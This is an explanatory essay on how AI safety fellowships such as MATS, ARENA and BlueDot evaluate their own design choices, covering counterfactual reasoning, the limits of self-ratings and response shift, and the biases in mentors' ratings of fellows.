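# How AI safety fellowships evaluate their own design choices

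## What a retrospective is asked to show

AI safety is the field of research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most people come to it from elsewhere, such as a doctorate in another science, a software job or an undergraduate degree. Since about 2018, a number of fellowships and short courses have begun teaching newcomers the field's methods and introducing them to its employers. Many of these programmes publish retrospectives, which are reports on how a cohort (the group that takes one round together) went, what became of its members and what the organisers will change next time. Programmes call their members scholars, participants or campers, but this section calls them all fellows.

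Four of the best-known programmes differ a good deal in what fellows do. MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs each fellow with an established researcher for a full-time project. Its programme announcement, *Autumn 2026*, describes 10 weeks in Berkeley and London, after which fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine-learning skills in person, and its eighth round ran for five weeks in London in May and June 2026. AI Safety Camp is a three-month online programme in which teams work on pre-selected projects. BlueDot Impact offers online courses of 25 to 40 hours, which people take in one intensive week or part-time over several. The work is mostly reading, writing and talking. Its *Technical AI Safety* describes two to three hours of study followed by a two-hour call with a facilitator and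 about eight peers, repeated six times.

The organisers normally write the reports themselves. AI Safety Camp's report on its tenth edition (January to April 2025) listed what each project had produced, though the camp has also commissioned an outside assessment.

ARENA's report on its eighth round is fairly typical of the longer retrospectives. It opens with the number of applications (571), starters (27) and finishers (26), and an average enjoyment rating of 8.8 out of 10. The organisers surveyed all 26 finishers before the first day and again on the last day, and most of the report compares the two sets of answers, skill by skill. It then covers the fellows' job plans, their complaints (hot bedrooms, a 40-minute commute) and the changes the organisers intend to make. Other programmes also report mentors' views. In its retrospective on winter 2023–24, MATS reported that mentors had evaluated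 56 fellows and thought 77% of them could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference.

### Who reads them, and what for

Organisers often write retrospectives mainly for themselves. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, a report on one of BlueDot's courses, Jones (2024) states that the purpose is to improve later rounds and that quantifying the course's impact is secondary. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) uses five cohorts of applications, mentor evaluations and alumni data to recommend how MATS should choose its autumn 2026 fellows.

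Funders also consider cost when they read similar material. In the funding case for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp compared $230,000 in stipends with three months of work by more than 150 people. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* is both a guide for anyone who wants to copy its 14-week part-time course and an appeal to funders for money to run it again.

Applicants mostly see headline figures. When MATS recruited for summer 2026, it told applicants that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. It also gave a total of 446 fellows over four years, but not the response rate or how many alumni the percentage was based on. BlueDot claims on its website that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months, but gives no sample size, response rate or definition of an impactful role.

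Even if both percentages are accurate, an applicant still wants to know whether she would get further with the programme than without it. A funder wants to know how much more happens because the money went there and not elsewhere. The organiser wants to know which feature to change for the next cohort. A count of successful alumni doesn't answer any of these questions, but retrospectives often treat it as if it did.

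### Doing well, and why

Suppose a programme must choose between 8 and 12 weeks for its next cohort. This is a realistic choice, since MATS gave its summer 2026 fellows 12 weeks and its autumn fellows 10. The programme's last cohort stayed for 12 weeks, and a year later 60% of its fellows held jobs in AI safety. The fellows did well, but whether the programme caused this depends on how many of them would have held such jobs anyway. To know whether the length caused it, we would need to know how the same people would have fared after 8 weeks, and the 60% figure is not evidence of that.

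ARENA's eighth round shows that a fellowship does not always cause its fellows' success. By the last day, six of the 26 fellows had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety that would start within four months, but the organisers report that all six had their offers before the course began. The course therefore did not get them those jobs, though it may well have made them better at the work. Another six fellows were in the middle of hiring processes, and the organisers trace two of those processes directly to the five weeks in London.

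ARENA asked its fellows what they thought of its five-week length. Twenty said it was just right and six said it was too short. The answers are useful, particularly because the six wanted time to consolidate rather than extra content. But none of the 26 had taken a longer version of the same round, so their opinions of the five weeks don't show what a sixth week would have achieved.

BlueDot added a session to its June 2024 course, making it a week longer. In that course, 67% of participants attended session 8, compared with 71% in the March course (Jones gives percentages but no headcounts). Jones suggests in one place that the extra week probably caused the drop. Elsewhere in the same report, he thinks it plausible that the June course was better at retaining people, since they had to stay a week longer, and he concedes that nobody knows what attendance would have been without the new session.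 The figures fit both explanations. The June course also differed from the March one in its advertising, exercises and project phase structure, so even a large drop would have had several possible causes.

### Programme effect and design effect

Statisticians keep these questions apart with a notation usually credited to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y1 if they take the programme and Y0 if they do not. The outcome can be anything that can be recorded, such as a test score, a number of papers, or a 1 for a person who holds an AI safety job after eighteen months and a 0 for a person who does not. An evaluator can observe Y1 for a fellow and Y0 for a rejected applicant, but never both for the same person, because only one of them happens. The outcome that the evaluator cannot observe is called the counterfactual.

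The programme effect on one person is Y1 − Y0. For a whole cohort it is an average:

average programme effect = (average Y1 among fellows) − (average Y0 among fellows)

A placement rate is the share of alumni in a defined kind of work at a stated time. To estimate the programme's effect, a retrospective also needs an estimate of the share who would have been in that work without the programme. This can come from the fellows' own guesses or from a comparison group of similar people who did not take the programme. Guesses are far more common; an audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes found none that had published a comparison group.

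For the choice of length, Y1 splits in two. Write Y1(8) for a person's outcome after the 8-week version and Y1(12) for the same person's outcome after the 12-week version, with everything else about the programme held fixed. The design effect of the four extra weeks is then

Y1(12) − Y1(8) = [Y1(12) − Y0] − [Y1(8) − Y0]

Y0 appears twice on the right and cancels, so an organiser who only wants to choose the programme's length doesn't need to know what would have happened without the programme. She needs two groups of fellows who are alike in everything except the number of weeks. In one respect this is easier than finding a comparison group, because both groups are her own fellows and will mostly answer her surveys. But programmes seldom vary one thing at a time. MATS, for example, made four changes at once between two of its cohorts.

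The two effects can also differ greatly in size. In an invented example, 60% of a cohort hold AI safety jobs a year after the 12-week version of a programme. If the same people had taken an 8-week version, 58% would have held such jobs, and with no programme 45% would have. The programme effect of the 12-week version is therefore 15 percentage points, while the design effect of the extra month is 2 points. Even excellent evidence of the programme effect would not establish the design effect, and an organiser who credits all 15 points to her current format will defend even the features that have no effect.

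### The average fellow and the last one admitted

On a fixed budget, an 8-week fellowship can add more people to the field than a 12-week one, even if its effect on each fellow is two percentage points smaller. Suppose the programme can pay for 480 fellow-weeks, and cost rises in proportion to weeks. It can take 40 fellows for 12 weeks or 60 fellows for 8. If the 12-week format raises each fellow's chance of working in the field by 15 points and the 8-week format raises it by 13, the expected gain is 6 people from the longer format and 7.8 from the shorter one.

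This assumes that the 20 extra fellows, whom the longer format would have turned away, would gain as much as the first 40. The relevant quantity is the marginal effect, Y1 − Y0 for the last people admitted. In the example, the original 40 account for 5.2 additional people under the 8-week format, so the extra 20 must add another 0.8, or 4 percentage points each, to match the longer format. The programme should shorten and expand only if the average effect on those 20 is above 4 points. It can't tell whether this is so from the average effect on last year's cohort, however well someone measured it.

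It is also unclear whether the marginal effect is usually smaller than the average. Some organisers hold that a few exceptional fellows account for most of what a programme achieves, in which case adding places for lower-ranked applicants would achieve little. The opposing argument is that exceptional applicants are the most likely to have entered the field without the programme. Their Y0, the outcome without the programme, may therefore be high, and a fellow can have the highest Y1 in the cohort and a programme effect close to zero. Someone near the cutoff may achieve less in total, but more of it may be due to the programme. Both arguments are coherent, and choosing between them requires data. Which effect matters depends on the decision. A funder deciding whether to close a programme should care about the average effect across all its fellows, while a funder deciding whether to pay for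 ten more places should care about the effect on those ten people.

### From satisfaction to reduced risk

So far Y has been a job, because jobs are easy to count, but funders don't support fellowships for the sake of jobs. In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick, an American scholar of workplace training, set out what is now the standard scheme for sorting the possible outcomes of training. It has four levels, each of which is supposed to lead to the next.

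| Kirkpatrick's level | What it means for a fellowship | The counterfactual, Y0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Fellows' satisfaction with the programme | None: people who stayed away have nothing to rate |
| Learning | Gains in knowledge and skill | What they would have learned elsewhere in the same weeks |
| Behaviour | Careers: applications, jobs, research, new organisations | What they would have done anyway |
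| Results | Lower risk from AI | The level of risk had they never taken part |

BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* describes much the same chain, in which courses motivate and equip students, BlueDot connects them to opportunities, and the impact depends on alumni taking action. ARENA's report covers the first three levels with an enjoyment score, self-ratings, and a list of jobs and applications. The average self-rating in language model evaluation rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10.

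Satisfaction can never show a programme effect because it has no Y0, although it can help to compare two designs that different fellows have rated. Learning does have a Y0, and it is high, because people who want to enter this field tend to study on their own. ARENA's fellows guessed that they would have needed about 9.6 weeks to learn the whole five-week course unsupervised.

A company that trains its sales staff can count sales every month, but AI safety has no comparable measure of results. The risk is the probability of disasters that have not happened, and the worst of them could happen only once, so there is no rate of occurrence that could fall after a good cohort. Even if there were, one researcher's contribution would be too small to detect among everything else that affects the outcome. It can also be unclear whether a contribution helped or harmed. People in the field disagree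 about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has made AI safer or has mainly sped up the development of more capable systems. Jones argues that even with perfect information about what graduates achieve and how much of it is due to BlueDot, the measure would change slowly, because many graduates need further training before they achieve much.

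Every measure lower down the chain is therefore a proxy that nobody can check against what it stands for. The sales company can find out whether its best-liked courses also raised sales, and can stop collecting the ratings if they did not. A fellowship has to assume the connection. Jones lists his assumptions that, all else equal, higher ratings for the readings, higher attendance, and more and stronger projects are each better. But all else is seldom equal. Between March and June 2024, attendance at session 8 of the BlueDot course fell by four percentage points, while the share of participants who submitted a project rose from 36% to 50% and the share of those projects that judges rated as high-quality rose from 42% to 56%. Most people would call that a better course, but the judgement that the rise in submissions outweighs the fall in attendance rests on a view about what makes a useful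 AI safety worker, and no later record of reduced risk will show whether that view is right.

The organiser choosing between 8 and 12 weeks is in the same position, with less time. Twelve weeks might make fellows happier and lead to more finished papers, while eight would let them start jobs a month sooner. She has to announce the length when applications open, which for ARENA was three months before the first day. If she runs two or three cohorts a year, it will be too early by then to see what careers most of the previous cohort will have. She will have to decide mainly on satisfaction and learning, the two levels furthest from the risk the programme exists to reduce.

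## What participants' own ratings measure

By the end of a round, most of what organisers know about fellows' satisfaction and learning comes from the fellows themselves. ARENA and MATS both survey their fellows at the start and end, and their questions are few and fairly similar.

Fellowships usually measure satisfaction with a single number. ARENA asks fellows how much they enjoyed the programme overall, out of 10. MATS borrows a question from customer surveys and asks how likely fellows are to recommend the programme to a friend or colleague. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2023) reports that in summer 2023, when 60 fellows took part in the research phase, the average answer was 8.9 out of 10 and nobody answered below 6. It also gives a net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less.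 MATS scored 69. Answers of 7 or 8 add nothing to this score, so it can look harsher than the average. Fellows rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average, which gave a net promoter score of 29, and a preparatory course with an average of 6.8 scored −18.

ARENA's before-and-after skill ratings run from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). MATS fellows similarly rated their breadth of knowledge before and after the summer, with 10 meaning they could talk to a researcher from any major alignment organisation and come across as fluent in its research agenda. The average rose by 1.75 points. MATS had not asked about technical skill at the start, so at the end it asked fellows how much theirs had improved compared with the summer they would otherwise have had. The average was 7.2, where 10 meant a significant improvement.

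ARENA also asks fellows, before and after, how confident they are that AI safety is the right field for them.

### ARENA's figures from 2.0 to 8.0

ARENA gives its rounds version numbers. In the table, an arrow shows the change from the average before the programme to the average on the last day. Ratings are out of 10 unless marked otherwise, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Round | Fellows | Respondents | Enjoyment | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Career confidence |
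|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, May–June 2023 | at least 16 | 15–16 per question | – | – | – | – | 12 of 16 more confident |
| 3.0, early 2024 | 11 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| ARENA 4.0, Sept–Oct 2024 | 33 | not given | 9.1 | 5.6 of 7, end only | 5.4 of 7, end only | 6.0 of 7, end only | 7.7 → 8.2 |
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 28 | 9.3 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
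| ARENA 6.0, Sept–Oct 2025 | 27 | 27 | 8.9 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 7.7 → 8.4 |
| ARENA 7.0, Jan–Feb 2026 | 29 | 29 | 9.7 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 8.3 → 8.7 |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 27 | 26 | 8.8 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 7.4 → 8.7 |

The second round is hard to compare with the later ones because O'Rourke and McDougall, who wrote its report, mostly asked fellows whether they agreed with statements. Of 16 respondents, 14 strongly agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job. Before-and-after skill ratings begin with round 5.0.

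In ARENA's fifth round, fellows' self-rated skill in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) rose from 3.4 to 6.1. The organisers concluded from this that the course had turned beginners into competent practitioners who could contribute to interpretability research, and they repeated the claim after the sixth and seventh rounds. Fellows may well have reached that level, but a self-rating of 6 or 7 shows only how competent they felt.

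The organisers have also interpreted high and low starting scores differently. The seventh cohort rated itself higher than earlier ones in reinforcement learning and evaluations, which ARENA took as a sign of an especially strong intake. The eighth cohort rated itself lower, although it came from the largest pool of applicants and had more members who held or were pursuing doctorates. ARENA put this down to academics from other fields being especially conscious of what they didn't know. Both explanations are plausible, but the seventh cohort's high scores could also reflect overconfidence, so the ratings can't show which cohort was better.

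Averages from fewer than 30 people also vary a good deal even when the programme barely changes. ARENA's fifth, sixth and seventh rounds had essentially the same structure and many of the same staff, though the housing improved in the seventh. Average enjoyment was 9.3, then 8.9, then 9.7. ARENA then expanded its curriculum more than it ever had before, and enjoyment fell to 8.8. That fall is not enough reason to blame the new material, because the score had just risen by almost as much with hardly any change in the teaching. ARENA's figures also contain small inconsistencies. Its report on the sixth round gives average enjoyment as 8.9, but its next report gives 8.7 for the same round.

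Fellows' work is the obvious check on their self-ratings. Each round ends with a capstone, a short project applying what they have learned. After the second round, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to add measures other than self-report and to judge every capstone on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and engineering practice. The reports on 4.0 to 8.0 contain neither these scores nor any independent assessment of the capstones. After the fourth round, ARENA linked to two projects that had particularly impressed the organisers. However, the organisers had run the course themselves, so they were not independent judges, and two selected projects reveal little about the other fellows' work. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so it could at least repeat a version of it on the last day.

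### Gratitude, ceilings and missing answers

Fellows have reasons to rate a programme generously. They have just had weeks of free teaching, often with free housing and meals, from people they have come to know, and they may want a reference or a place in the next stage. utilistrutil and colleagues acknowledge a related problem at MATS, where fellows may hesitate to admit difficulties to mentors who help decide whether they can stay on. Survey answers at MATS were also not always anonymous to the organisers. For example, one fellow who valued the programme's coaching at $40,000 later confirmed that the figure was not a typing error. Even when fellows answer honestly, these pressures probably push their ratings above those a stranger would give. Since each cohort has much the same reasons to be generous, the bias should matter less when organisers compare cohorts than when they quote a single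 score to funders.

Ceiling effects are more of a problem for comparisons. ARENA asked its seventh cohort how valuable it had been to work from the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety researchers. Of 29 fellows, 26 answered 10 and three answered 9, for an average of 9.9. Even if the office had been twice as valuable to the next cohort, the average could have risen by only a tenth of a point. With scores this high, the few low answers are more informative than the average. In the eighth cohort the average fell to 9.4, but 21 of the 26 fellows still gave a 10, so the other five must have averaged about 7. ARENA also reports that four fellows found the office so crowded that it affected their concentration.

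The top of the scale also limits how much skill ratings can rise. On building a DQN agent, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the seventh cohort went from 6.1 to 9.3 and the eighth from 3.3 to 7.9. The eighth cohort gained more (4.6 points against 3.2), but a cohort that starts at 6.1 can gain at most 3.9. Career confidence has the same limit. ARENA notes that it rose more in the eighth cohort (1.3 points) than in the seventh (0.4), and suggests that the programme works well as a way for people to test their fit for the field. Both cohorts finished at 8.7, so the difference in gains came entirely from where they started.

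Career confidence ratings are also hard to interpret because organisers count movement in either direction as a success. Two fellows in the fourth round became less sure that AI safety was right for them, and ARENA welcomed this as a comparatively low-commitment way of finding out. That is reasonable, since people who are wrong for the field do well to leave early. But it means the average rating can't show whether the course helps people judge their fit. To learn that, organisers would need to know whether the fellows who became more confident went on to do well.

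People who leave early or skip the final survey are likely to be less satisfied than those who answer. This hardly affects ARENA's most recent round, because only one fellow left early. A rating of 1 out of 10 from that person would lower average enjoyment only from 8.8 to 8.5. Earlier figures are less reliable. In the fourth round, only 12 of 33 fellows filled in a form about the new week on evaluations, and they rated their enjoyment of it 4.9 out of 7. The cohort's average would be 4.3 if the other 21 averaged 4, and 5.6 if they averaged 6.

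Some of the fourth cohort also seem not to have rated the programme as a whole. ARENA gives average enjoyment as 9.11. If all 33 members had given whole-number ratings, the average could not be 9.11, because a total of 300 gives 9.09 and a total of 301 gives 9.12. The largest group within the cohort that can produce 9.11 is 28, so at least five people did not answer, unless some gave fractions. Far more people drop out of online courses such as BlueDot's, so a survey at the end of one would mostly reach those who had liked it enough to stay.

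### When learning changes the scale

Suppose a fellow arrives having read one textbook on reinforcement learning. She doesn't know how much lies beyond it, so she rates herself 5 out of 10. Five weeks later, she has built several systems and met people who do this for a living. She now has a much better idea of what a 10 looks like and rates herself 6, but by this new standard she was only a 2 when she arrived.

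recorded gain = 6 − 5 = 1

gain by her final standard = 6 − 2 = 4

Psychologists call this change of standard response shift, and here it leaves three points of improvement out of her recorded ratings. If she had learned less and finished at 4 by her new standard, she would have recorded a fall from 5 to 4 despite improving by two points. Response shift can also exaggerate improvement. A physicist who finds the field intimidating might rate himself 2 on arrival, discover that his mathematics helps him a great deal, and finish at 6 believing that he had started at 4. He would record a gain of 4 points, twice the 2 points he gained by his final standard.

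Some fellows seem to judge themselves by a stricter standard at the end of a fellowship than at the start. In summer 2023, two MATS fellows rated their breadth of knowledge a point lower at the end of the programme than at the start. utilistrutil and colleagues suggest that the two may have realised how little they had understood before, or may have rated themselves inconsistently because they couldn't see their earlier answers. More fellows also named their publication record as a career obstacle after the programme than before it. Two months of research is unlikely to have damaged anyone's publication record, and one of the organisers' explanations is that fellows had underestimated the obstacle. In ARENA's sixth round, some fellows told the organisers that the ratings may have understated their progress, because they had not known at the start what they were missing. ARENA called this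 a difficult problem to solve robustly.

Response shift should affect narrower questions less. Fellows' idea of competence in reinforcement learning can become far more demanding during the course, but building a DQN agent means much the same thing before and after it. In ARENA 5.0 to 8.0, fellows reported larger gains on specific tasks in interpretability and reinforcement learning than on each subject as a whole. In ARENA 5.0, for example, confidence in identifying circuits (the parts of a model that carry out a particular function) rose by 4.0 points, while general skill in interpretability rose by 2.7. Response shift would produce this pattern, but so would a course that drills those tasks. The pattern didn't hold for evaluations in the last two of these rounds, when ratings for designing them rose by less than ratings for the subject as a whole.

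The usual remedy is to ask people at the end to rate their earlier selves again. The fellow in the example would answer 2, and the organisers would subtract that from her final 6. Both ratings then use the same standard, but the rating of the earlier self depends on memory and on what people expect a course to do for them. Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course did not improve their grades, but those who took it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, and so believed they had improved. A fellow who has given up five weeks of work has at least as much reason to underrate her earlier self.

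In the seventh round, ARENA tried a milder version, asking fellows on the last day how accurately they had assessed their own knowledge five weeks earlier. The organisers were thinking of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated their knowledge, underestimated it and got it about right. In the eighth round, most fellows answered the same question by saying they had been broadly accurate, while a significant minority said they had underestimated their knowledge and two said they had overestimated it.

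These answers show the direction of the errors but not their size, so nobody can use them to correct the skill figures. Equal numbers of over- and underestimates cancel out only if the errors are equally large. If the eighth cohort's answers are right and the errors were of similar size, its starting averages were a little too low and its recorded gains a little too large. Asking each fellow for a second number in addition to the original rating would take ARENA very little effort. It would not reveal the true gain, but a large gap between the two estimates would be a reason not to rely on either.

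### Ratings checked against tests

Education researchers have compared ratings with exam results, which fellowships have not been able to do. The best-known experiment is by Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*. They randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard into groups for two class sessions. In the first session, one group heard a polished lecture while the other worked through the same material in small teams, with the instructor stepping in to explain the solutions. The groups swapped for the next topic. After each session, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a multiple-choice test.

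The students who had worked in teams scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than those who had heard the lecture, enough to lift an average student to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. According to the researchers, struggling with a problem feels like failing to learn, while a fluent lecture is easy to follow and leaves people thinking they have understood it. An organiser who chose between the two formats using the students' ratings would have picked the lecture, which led to lower test scores.

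One class session at one university can't establish how often this happens, but *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) draws on much more evidence. It uses courses in which different teachers take separate sections and all the students sit the same exam. If students learn more from the teachers they rate highly, sections with better-rated teachers should get better marks. An influential 1981 analysis had found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and marks, which would mean that ratings account for about 18% of the variation in marks. The 2017 paper showed that the high correlations came mainly from small studies, while large ones found little or nothing, as one would expect if small studies tend to get published only when they find something. In its reanalysis, ratings explained at most 1% of the variation, and its own analysis of 97 such studies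 found no significant relationship.

Research on workplace and classroom training is more relevant to fellows rating their own skill than research on university students rating their lecturers. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann et al., 2010) pooled studies that had both self-ratings and measured knowledge, and found that self-ratings were more closely related to how people felt about a course than to how much they had learned.

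ARENA's fellows spent a week building reinforcement learning agents, and their self-rating for that task rose from 3.3 to 7.9. They almost certainly learned something about it, but the size of the gain is much less trustworthy, and so is any comparison between cohorts or teaching methods that rests on a difference of a point or less.

### Faults that fellows can see

These biases don't matter much when a fellow reports that her bedroom is too hot to sleep in. She experienced the problem herself, and we can assess her report without knowing what would have happened without the programme. If anything, gratitude would have discouraged her from complaining, which makes the complaint more credible than praise from her would be.

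ARENA has made good use of complaints like this. After the fourth round, several fellows reported maintenance problems in their housing and long commutes to the office, and some thought this had harmed their learning. For the fifth, ARENA raised the housing budget, booked earlier and visited every property in advance. It also gave successful applicants six weeks' notice after hearing that a month was too short. In the seventh round it put everyone in one building near the office, which fellows liked very much. Because the eighth cohort complained about heat and commuting, ARENA intends to require air conditioning in summer and give more weight to distance from the office. Fellows also fill in a two-minute form each day, which organisers use to choose programming partners, so they can address some problems within the same round.

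Fellows are also fairly good at noticing faults in teaching. In the fourth round they found code bugs in the new evaluations exercises, and in the eighth some reported getting only about halfway through the intended material on interpretability. O'Rourke and McDougall learned from the second cohort that a chapter on training large models was badly structured. Its median score for structure was 5 out of 10, compared with 9 for the interpretability chapter. They decided to move the most important parts of the training chapter into other chapters.

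Ratings are less useful for deciding how to fix a problem. Around ten of the 26 fellows in the eighth round criticised the morning lectures, most often for being rushed, while a similar number praised them. One suggestion was to lengthen the lectures and take the time from pair programming, in which two fellows work through the exercises together. But the Harvard students felt that they learned more from lectures, yet scored higher on tests when they had worked on the problems themselves. Longer lectures could therefore raise a fellowship's ratings while teaching fellows less. An organiser could check by trying both versions and giving fellows a short test at the end of the week.

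## What mentors' ratings measure

MATS asks mentors to rate the fellows they supervised. It can't test fellows the way a course can, because a research project has no answer key.

In summer 2023, utilistrutil and colleagues asked mentors to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they supported each fellow's research continuing. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if it stopped, a 5 that the mentor was unsure, and a 1 that stopping would be fine. The average was 8.1. In reply to a reader, the organisers added that 18% of projects received a 10 and 28% a 9. 94% received at least a 7, so nearly half must have received a 7 or an 8.

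Readers disagreed about what a 7 or an 8 meant. MATS also calculated a net promoter score for this question, which was 38, and that measure treats 7s and 8s as neutral. One reader therefore thought the 94% figure was closer to showing that 6% of fellows had failed than that 94% had succeeded. A MATS mentor replied that they were excited about many of the people who got 7s and 8s, and that giving a 9 or 10 felt wrong unless it was obviously justified. An 8 can therefore be stronger praise from some mentors than from others.

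Before answering that question, mentors rated four qualities separately:

| Quality | Meaning of 10 | Meaning of 5 | Average, summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | World class | Average for a researcher in this area | 7.0 |
| Breadth of knowledge | Could pass as fluent in any major organisation's research agenda | Not defined | 6.7 |
| Research taste | Could lead a research team | Notices being stuck, but may not see a better direction | 7.1 |
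| Motivation | Improving AI's effects is by far the main motive | Partly motivated, but might switch if it became too inconvenient | 8.9 |

Taken literally, the ratings mean that the average fellow finished an eight-week programme with clearly better technical skills than the average researcher in the same area. This could be true, since MATS had accepted only 15% of applicants and some fellows already had doctorates, but 37% of the cohort had a bachelor's degree at most. Mentors may have been comparing fellows with other newcomers, or treating 7 as a respectable mark regardless of how the scale defined it. utilistrutil and colleagues warn that mentors have different standards and priorities, and that some did not respond.

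The definitions also change between cohorts. In winter 2023–24, MATS defined a 10 as a very strong belief that the fellow should receive support to continue. The average was again 8.1, but a mentor can think a fellow deserves support without being very disappointed if the project ends. MATS also asked mentors what each fellow could achieve. Mentors thought that 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team and that 16% could found a research organisation. This question is more concrete than a rating out of ten, but nobody can prove a mentor's answer wrong.

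### Close to the work, and involved in it

A mentor can usually judge research better than the newcomer who did it. A fellow may see two months of work that ends in a negative result as a failure, while the mentor knows that the idea was worth trying and that most people would have taken longer to rule it out. Fellows also learn during the programme what expertise looks like, which distorts their before-and-after ratings, but an experienced researcher's idea of good work is unlikely to change much in a summer.

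Mentors vary a lot in how much of a fellow's work they see. About half of the summer 2023 fellows said their mentor discussed only their project's high-level details, and utilistrutil and colleagues note that mentors often have only an hour or two a week for technical discussion. Such a mentor has little basis for rating a fellow's code. Around a quarter of fellows chose their project from a list or had it assigned to them, so their mentors had less chance to see whether they could find a good direction on their own. Fellows may also hide their difficulties from the person who rates them.

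Mentors also have a stake in the ratings they give. They choose their own fellows, often after setting demanding tests, so giving a low rating partly means admitting that they chose badly. They may depend on the fellows' work, since progress on their own projects was one of the most common benefits that mentors named in winter 2023–24. And the rating has consequences. In 2023, MATS accepted 25 of the 33 fellows who applied for a four-month extension, based mainly on mentors' endorsements, the grades of fellows' research plans and whether fellows had won outside funding. A mentor who wanted to keep a useful collaborator therefore had a reason to be generous.

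Using ratings this way also makes them harder to check later. If highly rated fellows get another four months of supported research, they will probably publish more than the others, even if the ratings were arbitrary.

Mentors also usually rate alone. In summer 2023, MATS had 15 mentors for 60 fellows, so each mentor had four fellows to compare on average. It now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. When a mentor has supervised only one fellow and gives that fellow a 9, the fellow may be excellent or the mentor may be generous, and the rating doesn't show which.

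### One score or four

Most of what is public about recent ratings comes from *MATS fellow selection*, the analysis of MATS's records dated 10 May 2026. It is unsigned and hosted publicly outside MATS's own site, and MATS does not appear to have acknowledged it publicly. It draws on anonymised records of individual applicants and fellows, so it probably comes from someone at MATS or close to it. A remark that one data problem was "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI coding assistant did some of the writing.

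Its text also contradicts its tables in several places. For example, in the text, 25–35% of fellows in each cohort have an average rating of 8 or more, but in the table the share ranges from 22% to 40%. The tables are probably more accurate, but outsiders can't check them against the records.

Much of the analysis concerns applications to cohort 10.0 (summer 2026), but the mentors' ratings it uses come from cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, which ran from summer 2024 to early 2026. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, how much the fellow cares about reducing risks from AI). These four qualities differ slightly from those rated in 2023. The average rating in this table is the mean of the four ratings.

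| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating | Share at 8 or more | Variance explained by first component | Correlation with research-plan score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% | 62% | – |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% | 60% | 0.23 |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% | 66% | 0.11 |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% | 69% | 0.06 |

The first component comes from principal component analysis. It is the weighted combination of a fellow's four scores that captures as much as possible of the variance (the usual measure of how much scores differ) between fellows. The second component is the combination, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first component would explain about 25% of the variance if the four qualities were unrelated, and 100% if mentors always gave the same fellow four identical scores.

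In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, the part of the analysis that deals with this, the first component explains 60 to 69%. All four qualities have similar weights in it (0.44 to 0.53), so it is close to a plain average. We can also work out roughly how closely the scores are related. If every pair of qualities has the same correlation r, then

share explained by the first component = (1 + 3r) / 4

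and shares of 60 to 69% correspond to correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59. Fellows who score well on one quality tend to score well on the others, but there are plenty of exceptions.

The author concludes that mentors are mostly giving one overall score and that predicting this score is essentially the same as predicting any of the four. That goes too far. The second component explains another 21 to 23% of the variance in every cohort, although the text puts it at 10 to 15% and warns against reading much into it. Mentors seem to separate at least some qualities. In cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, for instance, fellows with higher coding-test scores tended to get lower ratings for mission alignment, while their ratings for domain skill hardly differed, according to *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*

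### Halo or all-round ability

The author also takes the dominant component as proof of a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person influences the scores for separate qualities. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were too closely related to be believable. A MATS mentor who enjoys working with a fellow might give her a higher score for AI safety knowledge without having discussed the subject with her.

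But the same pattern would appear if some fellows really were better all round. Someone who cares about the problem will probably read more about it and work harder, and good researchers often learn a new field quickly. Workplace ratings of different aspects of performance are also positively correlated. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, review this research and conclude that halo alone does not explain the common factor behind these ratings, though they find no agreement on what does.

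Principal component analysis can't distinguish the two explanations when all four scores come from the same mentor, but comparing ratings from two mentors who knew the same fellows could. If all-round ability explains the pattern, the fellows whom one mentor rates highly for research execution should also get high ratings for mission alignment from the other. If the halo effect explains all of it, each mentor's four scores will be correlated with each other but not with the other mentor's scores.

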